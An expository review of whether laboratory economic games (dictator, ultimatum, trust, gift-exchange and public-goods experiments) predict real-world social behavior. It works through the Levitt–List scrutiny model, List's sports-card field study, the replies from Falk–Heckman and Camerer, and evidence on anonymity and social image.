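# Do economic games measure real-world social behavior? The external validity of dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods experiments

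## The games and what external validity means

Economists and psychologists use economic games, which are short decision tasks with fixed money payoffs, to measure generosity, fairness, trust and cooperation. Participants sit in a university laboratory or at a computer at home, read the rules, and make choices that cost or earn them real money. They know throughout that they are in a study. Their choices regularly differ from those of a person who cared only about money, and many researchers read these differences as signs of *social preferences*, a willingness to give up money because of what happens to other people or how those people have behaved.

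Whether such choices show how people act elsewhere is a question of *external validity*, the extent to which a result holds for people, settings or tasks other than those studied. Many economists call this "generalizability". The question became pressing as the method spread. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List 2007) cites an earlier count showing that economists published more than 50 experimental papers in a year for the first time in 1982, and more than 200 in 1998. The article also lists the five games that dominate research on social preferences.

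### The five games

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but more than 60 percent of dictators give something, and Levitt and List put the mean gift at roughly 20 percent of the sum. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled about 25 years of dictator experiments, found a higher mean of 28 percent, with 36 percent of dictators giving nothing. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, still gives a mean of about 20 percent and credits it to Engel. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust with one important exception, the effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it. Researchers usually interpret the gifts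 as altruism or as a preference for fair outcomes, such as a dislike of inequality.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a stranger, the responder, a split of the $10. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knows this would offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments, proposers mostly offer between 25 and 50 percent, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Economists interpret the rejections as punishment of unfairness, or *negative reciprocity*. That interpretation is fairly strong because the responder gives up money to reject an offer.

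The generous offers are harder to interpret. Suppose a proposer dividing $10 thinks that a $1 offer has an even chance of rejection and that a $4 offer is safe. He would earn $4.50 on average from the low offer and $6 from the high one, so he would choose the 40 percent offer even if he cared only about money. A 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the average offer was 40 percent. Recipients in dictator games cannot reject an offer, so the gap between that 40 percent and Engel's 28 percent suggests how much of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different participants.

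In the trust game, the first mover decides how much of her money to pass to a second mover. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the second mover decides how much to send back. If she passes all of her $10 and it is tripled, he receives $30, and if he returns half, they each end up with $15. But he can also keep everything. Orthodox game theory, as described in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, therefore predicts that a selfish second mover will return nothing and that the first mover, expecting this, will pass nothing. She then keeps her $10, he gets nothing, and together they have $20 less than if she had passed it all.

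First movers in the trust game pass about half of their money on average, and second movers return more when they have received more. Levitt and List give the average repayment as nearly half of the transfer. Researchers usually call the passing "trust" and the returning "trustworthiness" or "positive reciprocity". These labels assume something about motive. A first mover may pass money because she expects some back or because she is generous, and a second mover may return money to repay a kindness or because he dislikes having so much more than she has. In 2004, James Cox proposed separating these motives by comparing the trust game with matched dictator games. According to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, a 2026 replication by Drucker and colleagues reproduced one of Cox's findings but not a second.

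The gift-exchange game is similar to the trust game but resembles a job. An employer offers a wage and asks for a certain level of effort. The worker keeps the wage in any case and chooses how much effort to supply. Effort costs the worker money and earns the employer more. (Some versions use buyers, sellers, price and quality instead.) The experimenter does not multiply the wage, so any joint gain has to come from the effort. A selfish worker supplies the minimum effort at every wage, which leaves a selfish employer no reason to pay more than the minimum. In experiments, employers usually offer more than they must, and effort rises with the wage. Researchers again interpret this as trust by the employer and reciprocity by the worker.

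The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and decides how many tokens *g* to put in a common account. Every token in the account pays β to every member, whoever contributed it, so that player *i* earns

$$P_i = e - g_i + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1 < n\beta.$$

The inequality on the right creates the dilemma. A player who contributes a token gets back less than a token because β is below 1, but the group as a whole gets back more because *n*β is above 1.

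In a game with β = 0.4, four players start with 20 tokens each. If all four contribute everything, the account holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the account holds 60 tokens and everyone receives 24 from it. The free rider also keeps his 20, so he earns 44 while the others earn 24. If one player contributes everything and the others nothing, he earns 8 and they earn 28 each. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 tokens for each token he contributes. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, but four selfish players earn 20 each when they could have earned 32.

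In games played once, people contribute roughly half of their endowment, which in this example would leave each with 26. In games of many rounds, contributions often fall toward zero by the end. Researchers have attributed the giving to altruism, fairness and conditional reciprocity. They have since looked for *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute more when others do, among those who manage real commons. The decline across rounds also means that a public-goods experiment has no single level of cooperation to compare with behavior outside the lab, so how cooperative people appear depends on which round is used.

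### Why the results mattered

The games were designed to be simple, and they became influential because of what economists thought they represented. If workers repay a good wage with good work even when nobody can force them to, firms may have reason to pay more than the going rate. If people reject insulting offers, bargaining can fail even when a deal would have made both sides richer. Public-goods games look like small models of taxation, charity and the upkeep of shared resources. Kenneth Arrow had already argued in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction contains an element of trust.

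*Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr's guide for other social scientists, presents the games as a menu of measuring tools. Levitt and List had this guide in mind, among other works, when they observed that researchers were using game results to argue that pro-social motives are important across a wide range of real settings. That inference holds only if the findings apply as well outside the laboratory as inside it. Levitt and List doubted that the laboratory is a reasonable guide to how much social preferences matter elsewhere, partly because people in an experiment know they are being watched. They did not deny that people have such preferences.

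### Four questions about carrying over

"Do the games generalize?" has no single answer because it combines four questions, and a game can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the levels match. If people give away 28 percent of their money in the laboratory, do they give at a similar rate outside it? A charity that wanted to forecast its income from game data would need the two rates to be similar. There is reason for caution, because levels vary with the details of procedure even within the laboratory. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. First movers sent different amounts depending on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the partner was a real person or simulated. The share that second movers returned depended on the multiplier. The measured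 level of trust therefore depends partly on the protocol, and anyone who applies it outside the laboratory has to say which protocol matches the outside situation.

External validity can also concern the *ranking of individuals*, meaning whether the people who give most in the game also give most elsewhere. A game can rank people correctly even if it gets the level of giving wrong. If three people give $5, $3 and $1 in a dictator game, and 50, 30 and 10 cents to a collector at the door, the game overstates their generosity tenfold but ranks them perfectly. If they had instead given the collector $1, $3 and $5 respectively, the average would match exactly but the ranking would be reversed. Researchers who use a game as a personality test, for example to study who volunteers or who repays loans, rely on the ranking and don't need the level to be right.

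Groups and societies may be easier to rank than individuals. One person's single choice depends a good deal on accident, and accidents tend to cancel out in a village's average. Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum, dictator and public-goods games in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences, which they related to patterns of daily life. Levitt and List recount that the Orma of Kenya recognised the public-goods game as a version of the *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school, and contributed generously. Ensminger reported in 2004 that ultimatum and dictator offers both rise with involvement in markets, although *Social preferences across different populations* cautions that Engel's pooled dictator data may point in a somewhat different direction. Involvement in markets is not generous conduct, so a correlation with it is indirect evidence at best. A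 direct test would compare how villages play with how well they actually share and maintain something.

The remaining question is about *treatment effects*, or how much behavior changes when one condition changes. One can ask whether a laboratory result predicts only the direction of an effect or its size as well. List gives the example of a laboratory study in which a lower price of generosity raises dictator giving with an elasticity of 2.5, so a price cut of 10 percent raises gifts by about 25 percent. It would be risky to expect a tax break on donations to have an effect of the same size, but reasonable to expect donations to rise. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, say the 2007 critique was aimed at the laboratory's point estimates and held that the laboratory is well suited to finding the direction of an effect. Much of the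 later dispute is easier to follow if one knows whether each side was defending a claim about direction or about size.

### Internal validity and four types of experiment

*Internal validity*, the counterpart of external validity, is the extent to which an experiment correctly identifies cause and effect among the people and in the setting it studied. List divides it into four conditions: each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, which comes in one well-defined version; chance decides who gets the treatment; the people assigned to the treatment receive it; and the researcher observes everyone's outcome, without more people dropping out of one group than another. Laboratories are good at meeting all four because an experimenter can seat people in separate booths, use a computer to assign them to treatments at random, and keep them until the end.

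These conditions protect comparisons, such as giving at a high price against giving at a low one. They do less to protect a single measured level. When an experimenter reports only that dictators gave 28 percent, there is no treatment to get right, and the worry is whether participants understood the task as the experimenter meant it. Not every experiment needs external validity. Levitt and List allow that a researcher testing a general theory may want an artificial environment because it gives the theory a clean first test. External validity is needed when someone draws a conclusion about how people behave in shops, offices or villages.

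In *Field experiments*, Harrison and List (2004) supplied terms for the intermediate steps between the laboratory and everyday life. They proposed six factors that determine how field-like an experiment is: the participants, the information they bring, the good involved, the task or trading rules, the stakes, and the environment. Economists usually reduce these to three features, which yield four types of experiment.

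| Type | Who takes part | Environment | Do they know it is a study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | A convenience sample, typically students | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the population of interest | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Framed field experiment | People from the population of interest | Natural task, goods and stakes | Yes |
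| Natural field experiment | People from the population of interest | Their ordinary activities | No |

A trust game played by company executives instead of students is an artefactual field experiment, which development economists tend to call "lab-in-the-field". In a framed field experiment, researchers might hire workers at real wages to do real work and tell them they are being studied. In a natural field experiment, researchers might send buyers to bargain with traders who take them for ordinary customers. These types are only a guide, and Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that some studies fit none of them neatly.

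List turns the classification into an accounting identity. Write τ^lab for a treatment effect measured in the laboratory and τ° for the same effect among the people of interest, in their natural environment, when they are unaware of any study. Then

$$\tau^{\text{lab}} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P.$$

The four terms are the parts of the gap that come from studying different people (*S*), the constructed environment (*E*), participants' awareness of the study (*A*), and including only people who agree to take part (*P*). Moving from the laboratory to an artefactual experiment removes the first term. A framed experiment also removes the second, and a natural field experiment removes the last two together, because people who do not know about a study can neither react to being observed nor decline to take part. The identity is useful for keeping track of explanations,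 but it does not give the size of any term. The terms also may not be independent. If students react more strongly to being watched than traders do, the shares of the gap attributed to studying students and to watching participants depend on which one the researcher changes first.

Even a natural field experiment measures an effect only for the people, place and time it covered. List gives the example of a retailer that runs one on its customers in Atlanta in 2026. A policymaker who needs to know the effect in Phoenix in 2030 still has to argue that the two settings are alike in the ways that influence the effect.

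## The Levitt–List model and the replies to it

Levitt and List express their doubts about laboratory experiments in a simple model of choice. They add a moral term to the usual assumption that people want more money, and let that term depend on who is watching. They claim no originality for the idea, which they trace to Adam Smith. The model is useful because it predicts the direction in which laboratory behavior should differ from behavior elsewhere, which gave critics a specific prediction to dispute.

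### The utility function

A person *i* chooses an action *a*, such as how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Her utility is

$$U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v).$$

*W* is the utility she gets from her wealth, which depends on what she does and on the stakes *v*. *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. The stakes also affect *M*, because an action that harms someone else more has a higher moral cost for her. The norm *n* is how strongly her society disapproves of the action, whether through custom or law. Scrutiny *s* depends on who is watching and how much attention is drawn to how she decides, so it is high when she chooses on television or in front of her children. The subscript *i* allows people to have different moral codes.

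If a choice has no moral side, such as that between a stock index and a bond index, *M* drops out and she simply maximizes her wealth. If the most profitable action has a moral cost, she gives up some profit to reduce that cost, and she gives up more when the norm is stronger or the scrutiny is closer. Levitt and List use this to explain why a visitor from out of town tips in a restaurant he will never return to, and why he probably tips more on a first date.

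Levitt and List name five influences on laboratory choices besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, the self-selection of participants, and the stakes. Laboratories differ from most markets in several of these. Participants know that a researcher is recording their choices. The experimenter writes the instructions but cannot control the habits and experiences participants bring. Students volunteer for experiments, while traders stay in a market because they are good at trading. The sums in experiments are also small.

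All of this should make people look more generous in the laboratory than in a financial market. Levitt and List think it very unlikely that a successful trader would end the day by finding whoever lost on the other side of his trades and giving them a large part of the profit, though participants in experiments routinely do something similar. People may behave more generously among relatives and close friends, or on camera, than toward an anonymous stranger in an experiment, so Levitt and List do not claim that the laboratory always exaggerates generosity.

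### A worked example

The general model leaves the shape of *M* open. The example that follows is an illustration and does not come from Levitt and List. A dictator has *v* dollars and gives away the share *a*, so her wealth is *W* = *v*(1 − *a*). She thinks an equal split is right, and her discomfort grows with the square of her distance from it:

$$M = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2.$$

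The moral weight *m* rises with scrutiny and with the strength of the norm. Giving slightly more costs her *v* at the margin and relieves discomfort worth *m*(½ − *a*). She stops where the two are equal, which gives

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{v}{m}.$$

If *m* is below 2*v*, the formula gives a negative number and she keeps everything. With *v* = 10 and *m* = 50, she gives a share of 0.3, or $3. Halving *m*, as a drop in scrutiny might, reduces the share to 0.1, and so does doubling the stakes while *m* stays at 50.

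| Moral weight *m* | Share given when *v* = 10 | Share given when *v* = 20 | Effect of doubling the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Under most changes to the example, scrutiny would still make her give more, provided only that being watched makes keeping each extra dollar more uncomfortable. It would not make her give more if being watched caused the same discomfort whatever she gave, or if she thought she was entitled to the whole sum and so felt no guilt that scrutiny could increase.

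The size of the effect is much less certain. Halving *m* from 100 to 50 lowers the share by 0.1, but halving it again lowers the share by 0.2. If her discomfort grew in proportion to the shortfall from half instead of its square, so that *M* = −*m*(½ − *a*) for gifts up to half, she would give exactly half whenever *m* exceeded *v* and nothing whenever *m* was below *v*. Halving *m* from 50 to 25 would then leave her gift at $5.

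Whether the model predicts larger or smaller shares at higher stakes depends on its functional form. Suppose *m* grows in proportion to the stakes, with *m* = 5*v*. Then *v*/*m* is always one fifth, and she gives 0.3 of the sum whether it is $10 or $10,000. If *m* grows with the square of the stakes, she gives a larger share of a larger sum. Levitt and List expect concern for money to grow relative to concern for fairness as stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions and cite a model by John Ledyard in which the stakes have no influence on contributions. They also note that the moral penalty for breaking a norm rises with the stakes, which works against their prediction. People forgive shoplifting, for example, more readily than the embezzlement of millions.

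An earlier and broader version of the article states the condition explicitly. Levitt and List (2006), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?*, assume that

$$\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial v}\right| < \left|\frac{\partial W}{\partial v}\right|,$$

meaning that a rise in the stakes changes the moral term by less than it changes wealth. From this they expect that people who would give $2.50 out of $5 would give more than $2.50 out of $500, but less than $250.

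The condition does not guarantee that result. In the example with *m* = 5*v*, an extra dollar of stakes adds 0.7 to the wealth term and subtracts 0.1 from the moral term, so the condition holds, but the share stays at 0.3. With *m* fixed at 50, the share falls, but so does the gift in dollars, from $3 out of $10 to $2 out of $20. The effect on giving depends on how the stakes change the cost and benefit of giving *a little more*, which the condition does not specify. Experiments in which higher stakes fail to reduce giving would therefore be evidence against one version of the model but not against its general form. Levitt and List describe the evidence on stakes as only partly consistent with their prediction.

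### List's sports-card study

Some of the evidence for the scrutiny prediction came from laboratory experiments, such as the double-blind dictator games of Hoffman and colleagues. The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is List's 2006 study, which observed sports-card dealers both in the laboratory and on the trading floor.

List began with a standard gift-exchange game in which buyers offer prices and sellers choose quality. The participants were experienced card traders instead of students, but they behaved much as students do. Sellers gave higher quality to buyers who offered more.

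He then kept the structure of the game but replaced the abstract good with real baseball cards. Small flaws greatly affect a card's value but are hard for an untrained buyer to see, so a dealer can take a good price and hand over a poor card. List had professional graders assess the cards after the sales. Dealers who knew they were in an experiment again gave better cards for better prices.

In the last step, List sent confederates to a sports-card show to pose as ordinary customers and offer dealers different prices for cards of varying quality. The dealers did not know that anyone was recording their behavior. Price and card quality had little statistical relationship when dealers believed the buyer could not have the card graded, or when they were unlikely to see the buyer again.

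The field data also show what made dealers behave better. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, the sales fall into three periods: before the announcement of a grading service, between the announcement and the service's arrival, and after its arrival. In each period, List compared local dealers, who might meet the customer again, with dealers from elsewhere. The six resulting combinations can be roughly ordered by how much a dealer's reputation was at risk. Before the announcement, neither group rewarded a higher price with higher quality. Dealers provided high quality when buyers could verify it and a long-term relationship was possible. Levitt and List's earlier paper compares this with a company giving discounts to repeat customers, which few people would attribute to social preferences.

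The study is strong evidence that these dealers' behavior in the laboratory was a poor guide to how they treated strangers on the floor, but weaker evidence about why. The last step made the dealers unaware of the study, but it also moved them from a setting that resembled the market into the market itself, so being observed may account for only part of the change. The dealers may also have had moral concerns even though they showed no gift exchange on the floor. In the worked example, a dictator with $10 gives nothing at any moral weight below 20, so weights of zero and 19 produce the same behavior. Al-Ubaydli and List allow for this when they say the dealers' social preferences were zero or weak.

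### Falk and Heckman: field results have the same problem

Armin Falk and James Heckman replied in 2009 that field results depend on the conditions that produced them as much as laboratory results do. As Al-Ubaydli and List present it, their argument concerns *additive separability*. Suppose an outcome depends on a treatment *x* and on background conditions *z*, which include the people, the place and the rules. If the outcome is the sum of one part that depends only on *x* and one that depends only on *z*, the treatment has the same effect under all conditions, so a result from one setting applies in any other. If *x* and *z* interact, a result from a card show may depend on its setting as much as one from a laboratory does. Falk and Heckman saw no reason to think separability more plausible for field experiments.

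Levitt and List had already conceded much of this. They wrote that their points apply "with equal force" to data from natural settings, and that nobody can simply extend findings about sumo wrestlers or card traders to other markets. The remaining dispute was over whether field experiments still have some advantage.

Al-Ubaydli and List tried to show that they do by defining generalizability formally. Let *Y* = *f*(*x*, *z*) be the outcome. The effect of changing the treatment from *x* to *x*′ under conditions *z* is

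$$g(x, x', z) = f(x', z) - f(x, z).$$

They call each combination (*x*, *x*′, *z*) a *causal triple*. A researcher has prior beliefs about the effect at every triple, studies some set *D* of them, and then updates her beliefs. The *generalizability set* contains every triple outside *D* about which she has changed her mind. This leads to three definitions:

- *Zero generalizability*: the set is empty. The results tell her nothing about any case she did not study.
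- *Local generalizability*: the set contains triples arbitrarily close to those she studied.
- *Global generalizability*: the set contains triples that are not close to those she studied.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether raising a sales tax from 10 to 15 percent increases revenue in a city with a mean income of $30,000, but she can run the experiment only in cities with mean incomes of $20,000 and $35,000. Revenue rises in both, so she raises her estimate of the chance of a positive effect in the $30,000 city from 0.5 to 0.6. This is a global generalization. It would have been local if she had drawn a conclusion only about a city with a mean income of $35,100.

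They answer Falk and Heckman that additive separability is needed only for global generalization. For local generalization, it is enough that *g* is continuous, so that small changes in conditions produce small changes in the effect. They then define a *natural setting* as one that could plausibly exist without any scientific investigation, and assume that economists care mainly about such settings. On that assumption, natural field experiments are more useful than laboratory experiments if results generalize only locally, because field results extend to similar natural settings and laboratory results to similar artificial ones. Field experiments are also more useful if results do not generalize at all, because they at least measure the effect in one natural setting. If results generalize globally, neither method is demonstrably better.

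The logic is sound, but the conclusion follows mostly from the definitions. If laboratories count as unnatural and only natural settings matter, a researcher who refuses to extrapolate far is bound to prefer field experiments. Continuity also guarantees very little. In the worked example, the share given is a continuous function of the stakes, so the result at $10 is a good guide to what happens at $10.10 but a bad guide to what happens at $20, where the share has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1. A charity in Ohio that reads about a field experiment on donors in Canada needs to know whether its own donors are similar enough for the result to apply, and continuity doesn't establish that. Al-Ubaydli and List admit that the caution behind their zero and local cases is extreme and that they drew the categories sharply for exposition. Most practical decisions require some global generalization, for which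 the formal argument gives field experiments no general advantage.

Their examples are more persuasive than the propositions. Daniel Rondeau and List tested whether announcing a large lead donation encourages other people to give. In the laboratory they found little sign that it raised more money, but it worked well in a fundraising drive among 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada. A fundraiser would be right to trust the second result, because it comes from people responding to a real appeal. In markets without a moral side, laboratory and field results are more alike. Prices in Vernon Smith's 1962 laboratory auctions quickly came close to the competitive prediction, and List found a strong tendency toward competitive prices among real traders bargaining face to face. The 2007 model implies this similarity, since scrutiny affects choices in the model only through the moral term.

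### Camerer: closely matched comparisons mostly agree

Colin Camerer, the experimental economist who had written the guide to the games with Ernst Fehr, defended laboratory experiments more broadly in 2011. He argued that nothing inherent in laboratories prevents their results from generalizing. Experimenters can adjust almost any feature of a study to resemble a particular field setting, except that participants are observed, which US rules on human subjects make unavoidable. When researchers have deliberately matched the laboratory and the field closely, he claimed, there is no replicated evidence that laboratory data fail to generalize to the central features of field data.

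Camerer also reanalysed List's card data. He agreed that dealers delivered much lower quality on the floor than in the laboratory, but pointed out that in some field conditions they rewarded higher prices more strongly than they had in the laboratory. When he focused on the data he considered the closest match between the two settings and used tests that do not assume a normal distribution, some differences that List had reported as statistically significant became only marginally significant.

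Al-Ubaydli and List's answers to Camerer varied in quality. They complained that his tests are rare, noting that the *American Economic Review* had mentioned one of them once and the other never. Rarity does not show whether the tests suit the data, and Al-Ubaydli and List chose not to run the simulations that would have compared the tests' power. They also reported that they could not exactly reproduce two of his three test results, but accepted that this did not much affect his argument.

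Their better answer is to Camerer's objection that a 2008 summary in *Science* plotted the dealers from out of town but left out the local ones. List's explanation predicts that local dealers will reward higher prices in both the laboratory and the field, because on the floor they have a reputation to protect. Both sides would therefore expect local dealers to behave alike in the two settings, so that result cannot decide between them. The cases that can are those in which a dealer had nothing to lose, and in those cases there was no gift exchange before grading was announced. Camerer's re-analysis is a good reason to be cautious about the precision of the estimates, but a result that slips from significant to marginal does not show that behavior in the two settings was the same.

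Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "matched" comparison between the laboratory and the field. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and List, employers gave some workers an unexpected gift. Those workers were more productive at first, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth hour of a six-hour job. Camerer counted this as a success for the laboratory because behavior in the first hour resembled behavior in gift-exchange games, which last about an hour. Al-Ubaydli and List counted it as a failure because economists had used those games to explain wages and unemployment, and people hold jobs for longer than an hour. Both readings fit the data. Camerer was asking whether a laboratory experiment can reproduce behavior in the field if someone designs it to do so, while Al-Ubaydli and List were asking whether the experiments economists usually run predict behavior outside the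 laboratory.

A match between laboratory and field averages can also mislead when errors cancel. List studied price-fixing among sellers in open-air markets, where "cheating" meant selling below an agreed price. Sellers who did not know about the experiment cheated more than sellers did in any of the tightly controlled framed field treatments. The laboratory treatment that came closest to the cheating rate in the natural market used students and neutral wording, so it was one of the least realistic. But among the 17 sellers whom List observed in both kinds of setting, behavior in versions without context was only weakly related to behavior elsewhere, while cheating in the more realistic versions predicted it better. The students' average may have been close to the market rate because several differences offset each other.

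### List's defence of the laboratory in 2026

By 2026 the profession had moved so far toward the field that List was arguing for the other side. He reports that the share of laboratory experiments among articles in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, and he rejects any reading of his field work as a verdict against the laboratory. His new model keeps the two terms of 2007 but puts a weight on them:

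$$U = [1 - \psi(A)]\,\pi + \psi(A)\,M, \qquad \psi(0) < \psi(1).$$

Here π is the person's income or market payoff, *M* is moral or social-image utility, and *A* equals 1 if she knows that researchers are studying her. Awareness therefore shifts weight from money to morality. In the worked example, a fall in ψ from one half to one third has the same effect as halving *m*. The model also assumes that people join a study when the expected benefits and show-up payment together exceed the cost and the value of whatever else they could be doing.

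In this account, the four types of experiment estimate four different parameters, so a laboratory estimate can differ from a natural field experiment's estimate without either being wrong. List complains that economists often report such estimates as competing measurements of the same quantity.

A drawback of this view is that if each design has its own parameter, no field result can contradict a laboratory result without a theory of how the two should be related. The new model does not determine that relation for treatment effects. In the table above, doubling the stakes lowers giving by 0.1 at a moral weight of 100, by 0.2 at 50, and by 0.1 at 25. Less scrutiny can therefore make a treatment effect larger or smaller, depending on the starting point. Researchers would have to measure the gap case by case, and List calls for research programmes that use all four designs.

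List finds five ways in which laboratory and natural field experiments compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the laboratory, researchers control the choices and payoffs but not who volunteers. In a natural field experiment, they avoid the problem of volunteers but must take the market as it is. Internal validity is also easier to achieve in the laboratory, since customers in a shop compare prices and may drop out of the data. List argues that open designs with consent are preferable whenever participants' awareness of the experiment does not change what is being measured. He defends covert designs by pointing to the Belmont Report, the founding US document on research ethics, which allows incomplete disclosure if the research needs it and the risks are minimal.

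His point about theory matters more for the games. A laboratory can satisfy a theory's assumptions exactly, so a failed prediction counts against the theory's account of behavior. In the field, the prediction might fail because the assumptions don't hold. But an experimenter cannot make participants understand the situation as she intends. Even if she announces that a game will be played once, people may still follow habits they learned among neighbors and colleagues whom they meet again. She would then mistake a habit of protecting one's reputation for generosity. List notes that Fehr and others reject this interpretation and take the generosity to be genuine.

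The last of the five concerns measuring basic parameters, such as a person's aversion to risk or the strength of her social preferences. List now says that the laboratory is specially suited to this, because it can impose the conditions under which a choice reveals the parameter. In 2006 Levitt and List wrote that laboratory experiments were "not well-suited" to estimating deep structural parameters. The emphasis has changed a good deal, but the two positions are compatible if the newer one is about what a choice reveals within the experiment and the older one is about using the resulting number elsewhere.

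### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchanges suggests. By 2011 Camerer accepted that dictator gifts partly reflect a wish to appear well-mannered. Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund, who also contributed to the debate, saw little or no disagreement about whether the qualitative results of experiments hold outside the laboratory. Both sides want more studies that measure the same behavior in the laboratory and in the field.

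They still disagree about what to assume when no such study exists. List treats awareness of being studied as a distortion and uses market behavior without that awareness as the reference point. Natural field experiments match this reference point by definition, because he defines it as what they measure. Falk and Heckman's argument suggests treating the laboratory as one more setting with its own conditions, no more distorted than a card show. The choice matters in practice because people make many real decisions, such as committee votes and church donations, in front of others. A market where nobody is watching may be a worse comparison for those decisions than the laboratory.

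## Anonymity, observation and reputation

A player in a laboratory game can have several audiences. The experimenter can usually match her choices to her name or seat. Other participants may see what she does. Some of those who find out may be people she will meet again, such as classmates or, in a village, neighbors. Levitt and List combine these audiences in one scrutiny term, but each can raise giving for its own reason, and a procedure that removes one may leave the others in place.

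Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suggested that dictators may fear that the experimenter will think them greedy, or that their choices will affect whether he invites them to later experiments. Strangers in the next booth have no say over invitations, so dictators can care only about what those strangers think of them. People a player will meet again can return or withhold favors, which gives even a selfish player a reason to be generous. List's card dealers had such a reason once their reputations depended on quality.

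### Why so many people give exactly half

In experiments, 20 to 30 percent of dictators typically give exactly half. Few give more, and the distribution often dips just below half. Concern for other people's opinion can explain this pattern, but a simple taste for fairness cannot. The dictator in the worked example above never gives exactly half, however large her moral weight. At an equal split, keeping one more cent causes her almost no discomfort, so she keeps it.

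Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, explain the pattern by assuming that people also like others to think them fair. Scale the sum to 1 and let *x* be the share given. The dictator's utility is

$$U = F(1 - x,\, q) + t\,G(x - x^F).$$

*F* rises with the money the dictator keeps and with her social image *q*. *G* is highest when she gives the fair share *x*^F, which is one half in an ordinary dictator game. The weight *t* measures how much she cares about fairness. Her audience cannot see *t*, so it infers *t* from her gift, and *q* is the result.

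A larger gift is good evidence that a dictator is fair-minded, as long as it does not exceed half of the money. A fair-minded dictator gives up the same money as a selfish one would, but she is more willing to do so because it brings her closer to the division she prefers. A gift of 60 percent makes the split unequal again, which a fair-minded dictator dislikes more than a selfish one does. The most fair-minded dictators therefore cannot show that they are fairer than others by giving more than half, so they all give exactly half.

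An invented example illustrates why dictators tend not to give just under half. Suppose the audience rates fairness from 0 to 10, and everyone who would deserve a rating above 6 gives half. The average rating for an equal split is then about 8, while a dictator who gives $4.90 out of $10 is rated 6. She saves ten cents but loses two points of reputation, so she would do better to give the full $5 or to keep a good deal more. More people give exactly half when they care more about their image, and fewer do when they have greater anonymity. To explain why many dictators give nothing, the model must also include people who don't care about fairness or people who don't care about their image.

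Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by letting dictators hide selfish choices. Their 120 students worked in pairs with $20 to divide, and everyone in the room learned each dictator's name and how much the partner received. With some probability, an extreme split selected at random replaced the dictator's decision, and the audience could not tell whether an extreme split was the dictator's choice. In one condition, the extreme splits gave the partner $1 or $19. When the probability of replacement was zero, 69 percent of dictators gave half and 3 percent gave $1. When it was 75 percent, 34 percent gave half and 48 percent gave $1. In the other condition, where the random split could leave the partner with nothing, no dictator gave $1 at any probability.

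People who cared only about the final division would have no reason to start giving $1 just because chance might have done the same. The result is strong evidence that image can drive giving. It is weaker evidence of how much image contributes in an ordinary game, because the experimenters deliberately put the dictators on display. Even when dictators lacked the excuse of chance, 57 percent in one condition and 69 percent in the other gave half, well above the usual proportion.

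### Hiding choices from the experimenter

Most dictator games hide the players from each other, but Hoffman and colleagues also hid the dictator's choice from the experimenter. They put 15 people in one room and 14 in another. One person in the first room volunteered as monitor and handed each of the other 14, the dictators, an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, took out ten pieces of paper in any mixture of bills and slips, and left the rest in the envelope, so all the envelopes felt equally thick. The monitor then took them to the second room, where each recipient picked one.

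In the working paper, two thirds of the 36 double-blind dictators gave nothing, only two gave half, and one gave $9. Levitt and List report that in the larger sample published in 1994, 12 of 77 double-blind dictators (16 percent) gave at least $3, compared with 22 of 48 (46 percent) under ordinary conditions. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving comes mainly from expectations about how others will respond and hardly at all from a private preference for equity.

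That conclusion is too strong, partly because the double-blind procedure did more than hide dictators' choices from the experimenter. Two of the 14 envelopes contained no money, so a recipient who found only paper could not be sure that anyone had been selfish. Andreoni and Bernheim gave their dictators the same kind of excuse, and it might lower giving even with the experimenter watching. Participants may also infer from the elaborate secrecy that the experimenter expects selfishness. Dictators also gave little without double-blind anonymity when they had earned their role in a current-events quiz and the instructions described the division as a sale. Their gifts did not differ significantly from those in the double-blind game (p = 0.09).

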